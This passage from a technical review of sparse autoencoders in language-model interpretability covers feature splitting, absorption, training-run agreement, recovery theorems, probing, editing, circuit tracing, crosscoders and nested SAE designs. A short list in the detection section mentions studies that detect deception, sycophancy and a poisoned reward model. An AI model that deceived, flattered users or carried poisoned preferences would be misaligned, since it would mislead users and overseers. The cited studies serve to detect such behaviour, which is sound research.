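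We should also expect shared parts if similar true features lie close together. Suppose all the features in a cluster have a cosine similarity of 0.55 with one another because they share one component. A single meta-latent for that component would explain 55 per cent of each feature, even if the network used them all separately. The unexplained part of the Einstein latent could be what distinguishes him from other famous German scientists.

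Researchers could help settle this by replacing the Einstein direction in GPT-2's activations with the sum of its meta-latents and checking whether the model still completes sentences about Einstein correctly. The decomposition uses only the decoder's weights, so it cannot show whether the network needs the unexplained part.

Peng and colleagues did the reverse, breaking down latents from a narrow dictionary into latents from a wider one. For example, one latent in their 4,096-latent SAE fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. They rebuilt its direction from latents in their 131,072-latent SAE that separated these meanings. Wide and narrow dictionaries can thus each be partly rebuilt from the other, so it remains unclear which latents are the basic ones.

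### Do training runs agree?

If a network has one true set of features and SAEs find it, the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights should make little difference to the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one in two ways, once to maximise the average cosine similarity between encoder vectors and once to maximise it between decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

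By this test, fewer than half of the latents were shared. Across nine runs, about 35 per cent of an average run's latents had no partner in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one for "the" and other common words in legal language, so a single run probably misses features that an interpreter would want.

Two other groups found more agreement. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width as a control for their stitching experiment. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs from different seeds and measured how often each latent reappeared.

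| Study | SAEs | What must match | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,072 latents | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160m, 32,768 latents | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 16,384 latents | Decoder | 75% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, several widths | Decoder | 94% |

These results are compatible because the SAEs and the tests differed. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in wider SAEs, and theirs were the widest of the three groups' SAEs with a width listed in the table. They also found more agreement with an L1 penalty than with TopK, and attribute the earlier results above 90 per cent partly to this difference. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this difference in SAEs trained on GPT-2. Between 76 and 81 per cent of latents in their L1 SAEs reappeared in at least 95 per cent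 of runs, compared with 50 to 62 per cent in their TopK SAEs. However, the L1 SAEs reconstructed activations less well, explaining 83 per cent of the variance at about 60 active latents per input, compared with 89 per cent for TopK.

The result also depends on the test, because a latent's decoder direction can have a close match when its encoder direction does not. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore reports both a loose measure, based on each decoder direction's best match, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter one.

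Two runs can also learn the same subspace but different directions within it. Suppose one SAE covers a three-dimensional space with three perpendicular latents, and another has a latent that points midway between them. Its cosine with each is 0.58, so it has no match at a threshold of 0.7, although it lies within their space. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such cases. Reordering or rescaling an SAE's latents leaves its output exactly the same, and within a group of latents that fire together, some changes of direction may barely affect it.

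Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. Different runs almost always found the 80, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the roughly 10 per cent of latents that almost never reappeared also occupied similar subspaces in different runs. But those subspaces had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of 768. A random direction has around 60 per cent of its squared length in a space that large, so the similarity is much weaker evidence of shared structure than agreement on a plane would be.

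The unstable latents also mattered less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions, and removing four times as many of them as stable ones still did less damage. They fired less often than the stable ones, and many responded to punctuation or word fragments.

Comparing training runs doesn't settle whether there is one true set of features. Runs could all agree on latents that don't match true features, because the training loss favors absorbing a general feature or building a latent for a common combination in every run. They could also disagree even if a true set exists. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the training loss, and there could be a unique best solution that training seldom reaches.

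Agreement is still a useful check on automatic descriptions of latents, which can score well even when few latents are stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found this when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

### Three targets

An SAE could be trying to recover any of three things:

- the data's factors, such as a word's first letter or the time of day that a sentence mentions
- the network's own features, whether or not they match those factors
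- a useful description, meaning a set of latents that helps a researcher to predict or change the network's behaviour

A network's features can omit factors in the data or reflect distinctions that aren't among those factors. Llama-3.1-8B's weekday circle shows no sign of representing the time of day, although that is a factor in text. The distinction between letters and digits in Bricken and colleagues' base64 latents seems to come from the tokeniser rather than from base64 itself.

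Evidence about one target can therefore mislead us about another. A latent that matches a labelled factor shows that the factor is readable from the activations, but the network may not use it. Disagreement between runs is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of the network's features, but each run may still provide a useful description, which is how Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAEs. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE's width to suit the task, and found that the best width for predicting a label from one latent varied between datasets.

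Claims that an SAE's features are useful also need separate evidence. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. A high score on one of these evaluations is therefore weak evidence that training found anything about the network.

### What the theorems guarantee

For the data's factors, the best-known result is negative. Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns models that learn from unlabelled data generated by independent factors. If there are at least two factors, an alternative set always exists that fits the data equally well. One can construct it as follows:

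1. Stretch and compress the scale of each factor so that it follows a normal distribution.
2. Rotate the factors together, so that each new variable mixes all the old ones. Independent standard normal variables stay independent after a rotation.
3. Reverse the changes of scale.

The rotated variables have the same distribution as the original factors, but each depends on several of those factors. A suitable decoder can turn either set into the same images, so even unlimited unlabelled images are not enough to tell which set is right. Learning the factors therefore requires further assumptions about the model or the data, such as sparsity. If two features are each rare, a rotated variable that mixes them is active whenever either is present, so the mixtures are less sparse than the originals.

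Labels can also help recover the underlying variables. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies networks that learn to classify inputs whose label probabilities are a softmax of a linear function of those variables. If the representation has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, the best network represents the relevant variables up to a linear mixture. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally a nonlinear distortion of them. Separating the individual variables takes stronger assumptions. One approach requires exactly one neuron per variable, non-negative activations and a preference for small activations. Another requires variables sparse enough that different combinations remain distinct after the network compresses them.

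Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when an SAE can recover the network's own features. They assume that activations are sums of feature directions, and they study a simplified SAE without offsets or an L1 penalty, in which each latent has the same encoder and decoder direction. It recovers the features if three conditions hold:

- Each feature is absent from almost every input.
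- No two feature directions have a positive cosine similarity.
- The dictionary has at least as many latents as there are features.

In this limit, hardly any input contains two features at once. Cui and colleagues also show what can happen when an input contains several. Suppose three features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two have opposite directions. Those two partly cancel, leaving 0.2, so the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing.

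Peng and colleagues assume that each activation is an exact sum of up to K features, that every combination of K features occurs at many different strengths, and that no small set of directions is close to linearly dependent. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of this kind can describe the activations with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would need at least 2K of them active on some inputs.

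This supports the idea of a fixed set, but the theorem excludes many combinations by assumption. A dictionary with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" violates the assumption about linear dependence, because the third direction is a sum of the other two. Ordinary SAE training does not enforce that assumption.

They also prove that a narrow dictionary with a nearly optimal loss and a suitable limit on active latents recovers the most common features first. A feature is guaranteed to be recovered if it occurs sufficiently more often than all the features beyond the dictionary's capacity combined. On this account, a narrow dictionary contains some of the true features rather than combinations of them. SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, whereas principal components, a standard non-sparse alternative,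 shared at most 15 per cent. This fits the theory, but the SAEs could also have learned the same combinations of features if those combinations were common in different collections.

For parent and child features, the guarantee covers when latents fire but not their directions. An SAE can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's latent and compensate by activating the parent's latent more strongly, without changing when either latent fires.

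Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, study agreement between runs instead of agreement with the true features, because the true features are unknown. They prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not be enough for runs to agree, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents.

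The classical remedies for non-uniqueness require either low mutual coherence, as in Donoho and Elad's guarantee, or restricted isometry, which means that every small group of directions is nearly perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues require restricted isometry only for groups that arise from pairs of inputs in the data. If the reconstruction error is also low, the data are dense enough, and the combinations of active latents vary enough, training on unlimited data should give nearly the same dictionary and activations each time.

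Their condition on variety fails for a correct parent–child pair. It requires that, for every latent, there are two inputs that both activate it and have no other active latent in common. Any two inputs that activate a "labrador" latent would also activate a correct "dog" latent, so they would never share "labrador" alone. If the SAE has absorbed "dog" into "labrador", the "dog" latent does not activate on labradors and the condition can hold. The guarantee could therefore apply to an SAE with an absorbed pair but not to one with a correct pair.

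### Good reconstruction without the right features

None of Plascencia's 200 SAEs recovered all 256 known features. Across all the SAEs, only 215 of 51,200 possible matches reached a cosine of at least 0.95, although the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly. For each setting, the final losses from different starting points agreed to three decimal places.

Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs across 165 settings, and again none recovered all the features. In the best setting, an average of 4.6 per cent of features had a match. A larger dictionary helped a little. In one setting, doubling it from 256 to 512 latents raised the proportion of matched features from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

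This doesn't contradict the recovery theorems, because the data didn't meet their conditions. Most inputs contained several features, but Cui and colleagues' guarantee requires almost every input to contain at most one. Among 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, the closest pair probably has a cosine of about 0.5. With a pair that close, Donoho and Elad's guarantee covers only inputs with a single active feature. SAEs without an L1 penalty might do better on the same data.

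The failure was visible only because Plascencia knew the true features. With a language model, nobody has a list of true features to check against, so the low reconstruction error and the close agreement between final losses would have looked like success.

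## What spreading costs an interpreter

The harm from spreading a factor across latents depends on how an interpreter uses them. A detector needs latents that fire whenever the factor is present, so splitting and absorption cause errors but exact copies don't. To remove the factor from a network, an interpreter has to find every latent that carries it, including copies.

### Detection

If a factor is split equally among m units, each unit detects only 1/m of the factor's cases. Absorption leaves gaps in a unit's coverage, like the one at "short".

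A common score for detectors is the AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A latent that fires on a share s of the positive cases and on no negative ones has an AUC of s + (1 − s)/2, or (1 + s)/2. If it misses half of the positive cases, its AUC is 0.75.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent for the phrase "living room" in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 latents. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations of them. By the formula above, a latent with no false positives would score 0.64 if it caught 28 per cent of the cases. The "living room" latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. This could be a split by language, but the test doesn't show whether other latents cover the French phrase.

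A detector can also combine latents. For each of 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these SAE probes with five methods that used the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression. To imitate a researcher with several tools, they picked whichever method did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

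With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and having SAE probes as an option slightly lowered the average test score. The option also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced. With mislabelled training data, or test data that differed from the training data, plain logistic regression did better on average.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this share to 19.6 per cent, but it fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines could also use all the tokens.

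These results may reflect more than the effect of spreading. Probes with 128 latents did better than probes with 16, which could be because factors are spread, but also because a task may depend on several factors. A large probe can add up the pieces of a split factor, so the remaining gap probably has other causes as well, such as information that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Artificial data rule out the explanation that SAE latents do worse than linear probes because the features aren't directions. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, all of them linear, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974, whereas the best SAE's latents averaged about 0.88 on the features they matched best. But the SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so hedging contributes to the gap along with absorption.

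Other results from 2026 are mixed:

- For detecting deception in Gemma-2-27B, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that SAE latents usually did as well as raw activations or slightly worse.
- For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the SAE probe in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) was less accurate but easier to interpret, because it relied on a handful of latents with large weights.
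- For monitoring topics, *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) found that SAEs weren't necessary for accuracy but made detectors smaller. Detectors with a fixed set of SAE inputs had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for those that read Gemma 3 4B's raw activations.
- *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) is a clear exception. In a poisoned reward model (a model that scores answers), a detector using SAE latents scored between 92.7 and 99.9 on six measures, and a linear probe on raw activations scored between 49.2 and 88.8. Other classifiers on the raw activations didn't close the gap.

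### Editing

An edit changes one attribute of an input inside the network without changing the others. Makelov and colleagues tested this on their sentences about Mary and John, which have three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the names appear. With the dictionary they built from labels, swapping one vector was enough to edit any one of them.

They tested SAEs as follows:

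1. Take two prompts that differ only in the attribute to be changed, and record the activations and active latents for each.
2. Remove some of the original prompt's latents and add some of the other prompt's, with at most k changes in total. Choose the changes one at a time to bring the activation as close as possible to the other prompt's.
3. Check whether the model predicts the same word as when it receives the other prompt's activation in full.

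With SAEs trained only on the task sentences, two to six feature changes could alter the name order and, to a small extent, the non-repeated name. With SAEs trained on general web text, it often took 32 or more to have a noticeable effect. The web-text SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on the task sentences with their decoder directions frozen at random values. Some edits made with the web-text SAEs removed nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed, which is closer to replacing the activation than to editing one attribute.

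The figure of 32 suggests that many active latents each carry a little of the attribute, or that the dictionary has no good latent for it. A clean split cannot explain the figure, because the procedure chooses latents separately for each prompt. If only one piece fires on each prompt, the edit needs just one removal and one addition, even when ten pieces share the name order. Makelov and colleagues found an example of missing latents at one attention head, where both names affected the answer. Their SAEs learned clear latents for the non-repeated name but few for the repeated one. The non-repeated name's vectors were slightly longer in the labelled dictionary, and when the researchers shrank them, more latents for the repeated name appeared. The researchers didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly, so better ones might need fewer changes.

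Spreading can also make a factor look unimportant when a researcher ablates one latent. Suppose that removing a factor completely lowers the correct answer's score by 1 whenever the factor is present, and that removing part of its direction lowers the score proportionally.

| How the SAE represents the factor | Average fall from ablating one latent | Fall on inputs where that latent fires |
|---|---|---|
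| One latent | 1 | 1 |
| Ten equal pieces | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ten equal copies | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A general latent with a fifth of its cases absorbed | 0.8 | 1 |

Measuring an ablation's effect only where the latent fires solves the problem for a split, but not for copies. With copies, the result can be even more misleading if the effect isn't proportional to how much of the direction is removed. If the later layers respond fully as long as half of the direction remains, ablating either of two equal copies has no effect, but ablating both removes the factor. With absorption, ablating the general latent does nothing on the absorbed cases because it is already inactive there. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the factor on those inputs.

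Ablating all the carriers together avoids these errors for splits and copies. With absorption, ablating them all also removes the specific feature, so the researcher instead has to remove just the general feature's direction from the absorbing latent.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing follows the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace parts of a model with a transcoder whose latents can send output to all later layers. They then draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes include the active latents, and its edges show how strongly one node affects another. Even after they remove the least important nodes, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

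Splits and copies add to this number. In one prompt, the model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents fired on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, and all three raised the activity of the same later latents. Ameisen and colleagues therefore grouped them by hand into a single unit, a "supernode".

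Such a grouping assumes that:

- the differences between the members don't matter for this prompt
- the members promote one another
- their effects on later nodes have the same sign

The assumption about signs matters because researchers usually test a supernode by changing all its members together. If one latent raises an answer's score by 3 and another lowers it by 2, suppressing both lowers the score by only 1, and the group looks less important than either member. *ADAG* (2026) presents an automatic grouping method and reports that latents with similar inputs often have opposite effects on the output. The method calculates one similarity for inputs and another for effects, sets negative values to zero, and takes their harmonic mean. Two latents with opposite effects therefore have a combined similarity of zero, however similar their inputs are.

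A group of latents that works for one prompt may not work for another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no latent fired on all twelve. The latents also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A researcher who studies one prompt would find only some of the latents that make the model say "during", which makes it hard to tell whether the same mechanism operates on other prompts.

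Grouping also takes time. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, cite an estimate of one to two researcher-hours for a full graph. They had a language model describe each latent and sort the descriptions into groups, at a cost of about 60 cents per graph of 585 latents. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the model put an average of about 208 latents into 8 groups, or 26 per group. A group can include related concepts and latents from different layers, so its size is not a count of the pieces or copies of one factor.

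Patel and colleagues tested the groups by having a language model pick out the texts that activated a member, using only the group's description. The model was right 83 per cent of the time for groups made automatically and 82 per cent for groups made by people. In 97 of 100 prompts that require an intermediate step, such as finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate place. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, so the members of each group had more in common than their descriptions. On arithmetic, though, the labels were too coarse to capture the known steps.

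### Comparing two models

Duplication can also make an old concept look new. A crosscoder is a dictionary that researchers train on two models together, for example a language model before and after chat training. Each latent has one activation but two decoder directions, one per model. If the direction for the original ("base") model is nearly zero in length, the latent seems to represent a concept that only the chat model has.

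Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show why this conclusion can be wrong. The L1 penalty for a latent is its activation times the sum of the lengths of its two directions. Suppose both models represent a concept with strength 1:

| Representation | L1 penalty | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 | 1 |
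| One latent for each model | 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty doesn't favour one shared latent over a separate latent for each model, just as it doesn't discourage exact copies in an ordinary SAE. If each model has its own latent, an interpreter would wrongly conclude that one concept had disappeared and another had emerged. Minder and colleagues call the general problem "latent decoupling" and found pairs of base-only and chat-only latents with a cosine similarity of 1.

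The L1 penalty can also hide a concept's presence in the base model when the concept is weaker there, an effect called "complete shrinkage". The penalty reduces each model's contribution by λ/2. If λ is 0.4 and the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the contributions become 0.8 and 0, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues calculate how much of a latent's chat direction best fits the base model's activations, and divide this by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The test reveals decoupling when applied to the base model's reconstruction, and shrinkage when applied to the reconstruction error.

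"Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning" trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. With an L1 penalty, 3,176 latents looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed a test of whether they really were. The paper then replaced L1 with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active, so using two latents for one concept takes up two places instead of one. Hardly any of the chat-only latents found this way failed the test.

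They then added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to the chat model's own. Adding all the latents closed 78 per cent of the gap for both crosscoders, over nine tokens near the start of a response. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured as much of the change as the other one, but the lengths of its directions were a poor guide to which latents mattered.

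| Crosscoder | Half that looked most specific to chat | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Closed 50% of the gap | Closed 6% |
| L1 | No better than the other half | At least as good |

When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by their own test instead, the top half did nearly as well as the top half of the BatchTopK latents. But they mainly studied the middle layers of small models, and their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now occurs in different situations.

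Crosscoders can also make the opposite error. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues that the usual loss favours shared latents because a shared latent can reduce the error for both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that crosscoders trained with this loss overestimate what two models share when the models' activations differ substantially. BatchTopK could contribute to the problem because it limits how many latents can be active across a batch. If two different concepts, one in each model, occur on the same inputs, a single latent can represent both, which leaves room for another latent to be active.

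### When fine units help

Despite these costs, fine splits can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to look for and that a single latent would hide. Minder and colleagues found several latents related to the chat model's refusals. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to prejudice, and fires on a statement of dislike for French people but not on "How to build a bomb?"

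A latent can also expose a problem in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that fires on ungrammatical text, and its activations conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Three language models labelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25 per cent of the original labels. But ordinary logistic regression also exposed the same errors, so finding them didn't require an SAE.

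Fine units may be more useful when there are no labels for the thing an interpreter wants to detect. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) looked for unsafe text without using any unsafe examples. For one method, switching from raw activations to SAE latents raised the average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. The paper attributes the success of such detection to different kinds of text activating different small sets of latents. This supports using sparse units, but doesn't show that splitting them further would help.

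A split feature is also easier to repair than a polysemantic latent. A detector can combine the pieces of a split feature by checking whether any of them is active, but it can't tell which of a polysemantic latent's meanings is present from the latent's activation alone.

Grouping the pieces into one detector works only if the interpreter can find them all and together they cover every case. Their false positives also add up. If each of 64 pieces fires wrongly on 0.1 per cent of other inputs, the combined detector could fire wrongly on up to 6.4 per cent of them. Grouping also cannot recover a rare feature that the SAE left out because it used its latents for finer versions of common ones.

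## Training methods that keep general and specific features together

A narrow SAE learns general latents but has too few latents to include many specific ones. A wide SAE has enough for both, but its loss does not encourage a general latent to stay active on inputs that specific latents already cover. Researchers often train SAEs at several widths and compare them, which takes a lot of compute. Some newer designs instead change the training so that a single SAE keeps both kinds of latent.

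### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE consists of several dictionaries, each contained in the next, like Russian nesting dolls. Two groups independently developed the idea and chose the same name, as one group recounts in a forum post, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and colleagues then described it in a joint paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

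The latents have a fixed order. The smallest dictionary contains only the first few latents, the next contains those and some more, and the largest contains all of them. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the input without help from latents outside it. If x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary and x̂ₙ the one from the largest, the loss is

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

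plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. The encoder runs only once, so a latent has the same activation in every reconstruction that includes it. If an early latent stays silent on some inputs, a later latent can fill the gap in the larger dictionaries but not in the smaller ones, where the error rises.

Suppose a parent feature has two children. The parent occurs alone on 10 per cent of inputs, with the first child on another 10 per cent, and with the second child on another 10 per cent. The other 70 per cent of inputs contain none of the three features. Every feature has strength 1, and the feature directions are perpendicular unit vectors. The SAE has one latent for each feature, and its smaller dictionary contains only the parent latent. The table gives averages over all inputs for three possible solutions.

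| Solution | Active latents | Error, small dictionary | Error, full dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: the parent latent fires on all its cases | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Absorbed: the parent latent fires only when the parent occurs alone | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Hedged: the parent latent tilts towards both children | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Ordinary SAE training would favor absorption, which uses fewer active latents and has no error in the full dictionary. In a Matryoshka SAE, absorption doubles the small dictionary's error, because the small dictionary reconstructs neither the parent nor the child whenever a child is present. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2 on the full dictionary, absorption would reduce the penalty by only about 0.02 while increasing the error by 0.20.

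The bottom row shows the drawback of this protection, which is hedging. The small dictionary has no latents for the children, so it mixes some of each into the parent latent's direction. The total error in this example is lowest when each child's component is about 0.28 times the parent's. The parent latent still fires on the right inputs, but using it to edit the network would also add a little of both children. The innermost dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment had 2,048 latents, within the range where Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found strong hedging.

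Nesting also doesn't prevent absorption between latents in the same innermost dictionary. If a parent and child are both among the first 2,048 latents, every reconstruction includes both, so the incentive for absorption remains.

### Reported effects

Bussmann and colleagues first used artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. In a standard SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. In a Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents kept firing, and the decoder directions closely matched the true features, with small overlaps.

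The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a latent for female names that had no such gaps.

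Their main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and five nested dictionaries, the largest with 65,536 latents. With an average of 40 active latents, absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and representing a first letter took one latent on average, compared with three in a BatchTopK SAE. The reconstruction explained 70 per cent of the variance rather than 72, and training took about 50 per cent longer. When more latents could be active, replacing Gemma's activations with the reconstructions affected its predictions about as much as using reconstructions from other designs.

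The latents also shared less information with one another. In a separate experiment, a meta-SAE explained 42 per cent of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions, compared with 55 per cent for a BatchTopK SAE.

Giving less weight to the smaller dictionaries improved the effect on Gemma's predictions but increased absorption. Using three dictionaries instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but made the latents harder to interpret. On networks trained to play chess and Othello, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage over other designs and did slightly worse when many latents were active.

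### Tree SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't record which latents are parents of which. Researchers usually look for parent-child pairs after training using activation coverage, the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires. Coverage near 1 should mean that the child is a special case of the parent.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this condition isn't enough. One latent in the paper responded to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", and seemed to have three children. Two responded to particular kinds of time expression, but the third responded to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fired weakly on those words too, so the coverage was perfect. A latent that fires on a large share of tokens can also look like the parent of many unrelated latents. One such latent fired on 20 per cent of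 tokens and had no clear meaning.

They therefore add a reconstruction condition. For each proposed pair, they train a linear probe to predict when the child fires, and treat the probe's direction as the child's concept. They then compute the cosine similarity between this direction and each latent's decoder direction. The pair's score is the smaller of the two similarities, so it is high only if both latents help to reconstruct the concept. The political latent and its supposed parent scored low.

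The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself either. A latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the concept of the "Monday" latent more closely than the time latent did, although the prefix latent isn't a more general version of "Monday".

A Tree SAE builds both conditions into training:

1. Its latents are arranged in layers, and each latent below the top layer can have a parent in a higher one. (Some have no parent.)
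2. If the parent is silent, the SAE sets the child's activation to zero.
3. The top layer has to reconstruct the input by itself, then the top two layers together, and so on, as in a Matryoshka SAE.
4. At intervals during training, latents that have stopped firing move to parents whose inputs have a large total error.

The rule in step 2 prevents the most damaging form of absorption between a parent latent and its assigned child. If a "starts with S" latent did not fire on "short", its child for "short" would not fire either, so the child could not replace it there. The parent may still fire only weakly, though, and a latent with a different parent could still replace it.

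Cao and colleagues also argue mathematically that step 3 keeps parents relevant to their children. Suppose the parent and child directions are perpendicular, and their cosine similarities with the child's concept are a and b. With the best activations, the errors are

- ordinary loss: 1 − a² − b²
- layered loss: 2 − 2a² − b²

If the parent is unrelated (a = 0) and the child matches the concept exactly (b = 1), the ordinary loss is zero even though the parent is irrelevant. The layered loss is 1, so training with it favours a more relevant parent. But the layered loss is lowest at a = 1 and b = 0, where the parent represents only the child's concept and the child contributes nothing. The argument therefore rules out unrelated parents but doesn't guarantee a useful pair. This outcome may be prevented in practice when a parent has several different children, because it can't match all of them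 exactly, but the model has only one child.

In tests on GPT-2 small with about 24,000 latents, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar rates of absorption and splitting, and both did better than a TopK SAE. The Tree SAE reconstructed activations better than either. It also had substantially more parent-child pairs in which both directions were among the five best matches for the child's concept. That score somewhat favours the Tree SAE, because Cao and colleagues designed it to meet the condition being scored. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3 per cent of the time, so they were mostly not duplicates.

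Some assigned pairs still violated the reconstruction condition, and the rigid tree left more latents unused than other designs. In one four-layer SAE, moving unused latents to new parents reduced the share of unused latents in the third layer from 8 per cent to almost zero.

### Matching pursuit and a reusable core

Matching pursuit changes the encoder instead of the loss. It selects the latent that best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses it in an SAE meant to capture hierarchies. According to Cao and colleagues, it recovered a hierarchy in artificial data that neither a BatchTopK nor a Matryoshka SAE could fully reconstruct.

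On GPT-2 small, however, Cao and colleagues found that the matching pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than a TopK SAE. This is likely because matching pursuit does nothing to stop a specific latent from absorbing a general one. If the "short" latent already includes the "starts with S" direction, it matches "short" better than the general latent does, so the encoder selects it first, leaving little of the S direction for the general latent to match.

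Matryoshka latents can still be redundant and vary between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) try to make them more consistent in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. After each run, they select the latents that contribute most to Gemma-2-2B's predictions, keep their encoder directions fixed, and retrain everything else. After seven rounds, a core of 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds. Fixing the directions guarantees some of this consistency, so the result shows that the directions remain useful with a new decoder, but not that separate runs would each produce them.

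### What SAEBench measures

Much of the evidence for these designs comes from SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. It has eight metrics:

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the language model still predicts text well when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations |
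| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's description to predict when it fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can detect a labelled concept |
| Absorption | Whether first-letter latents have gaps that other latents fill |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language |
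| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few latents removes a bias from a classifier, such as a link between gender and profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact |

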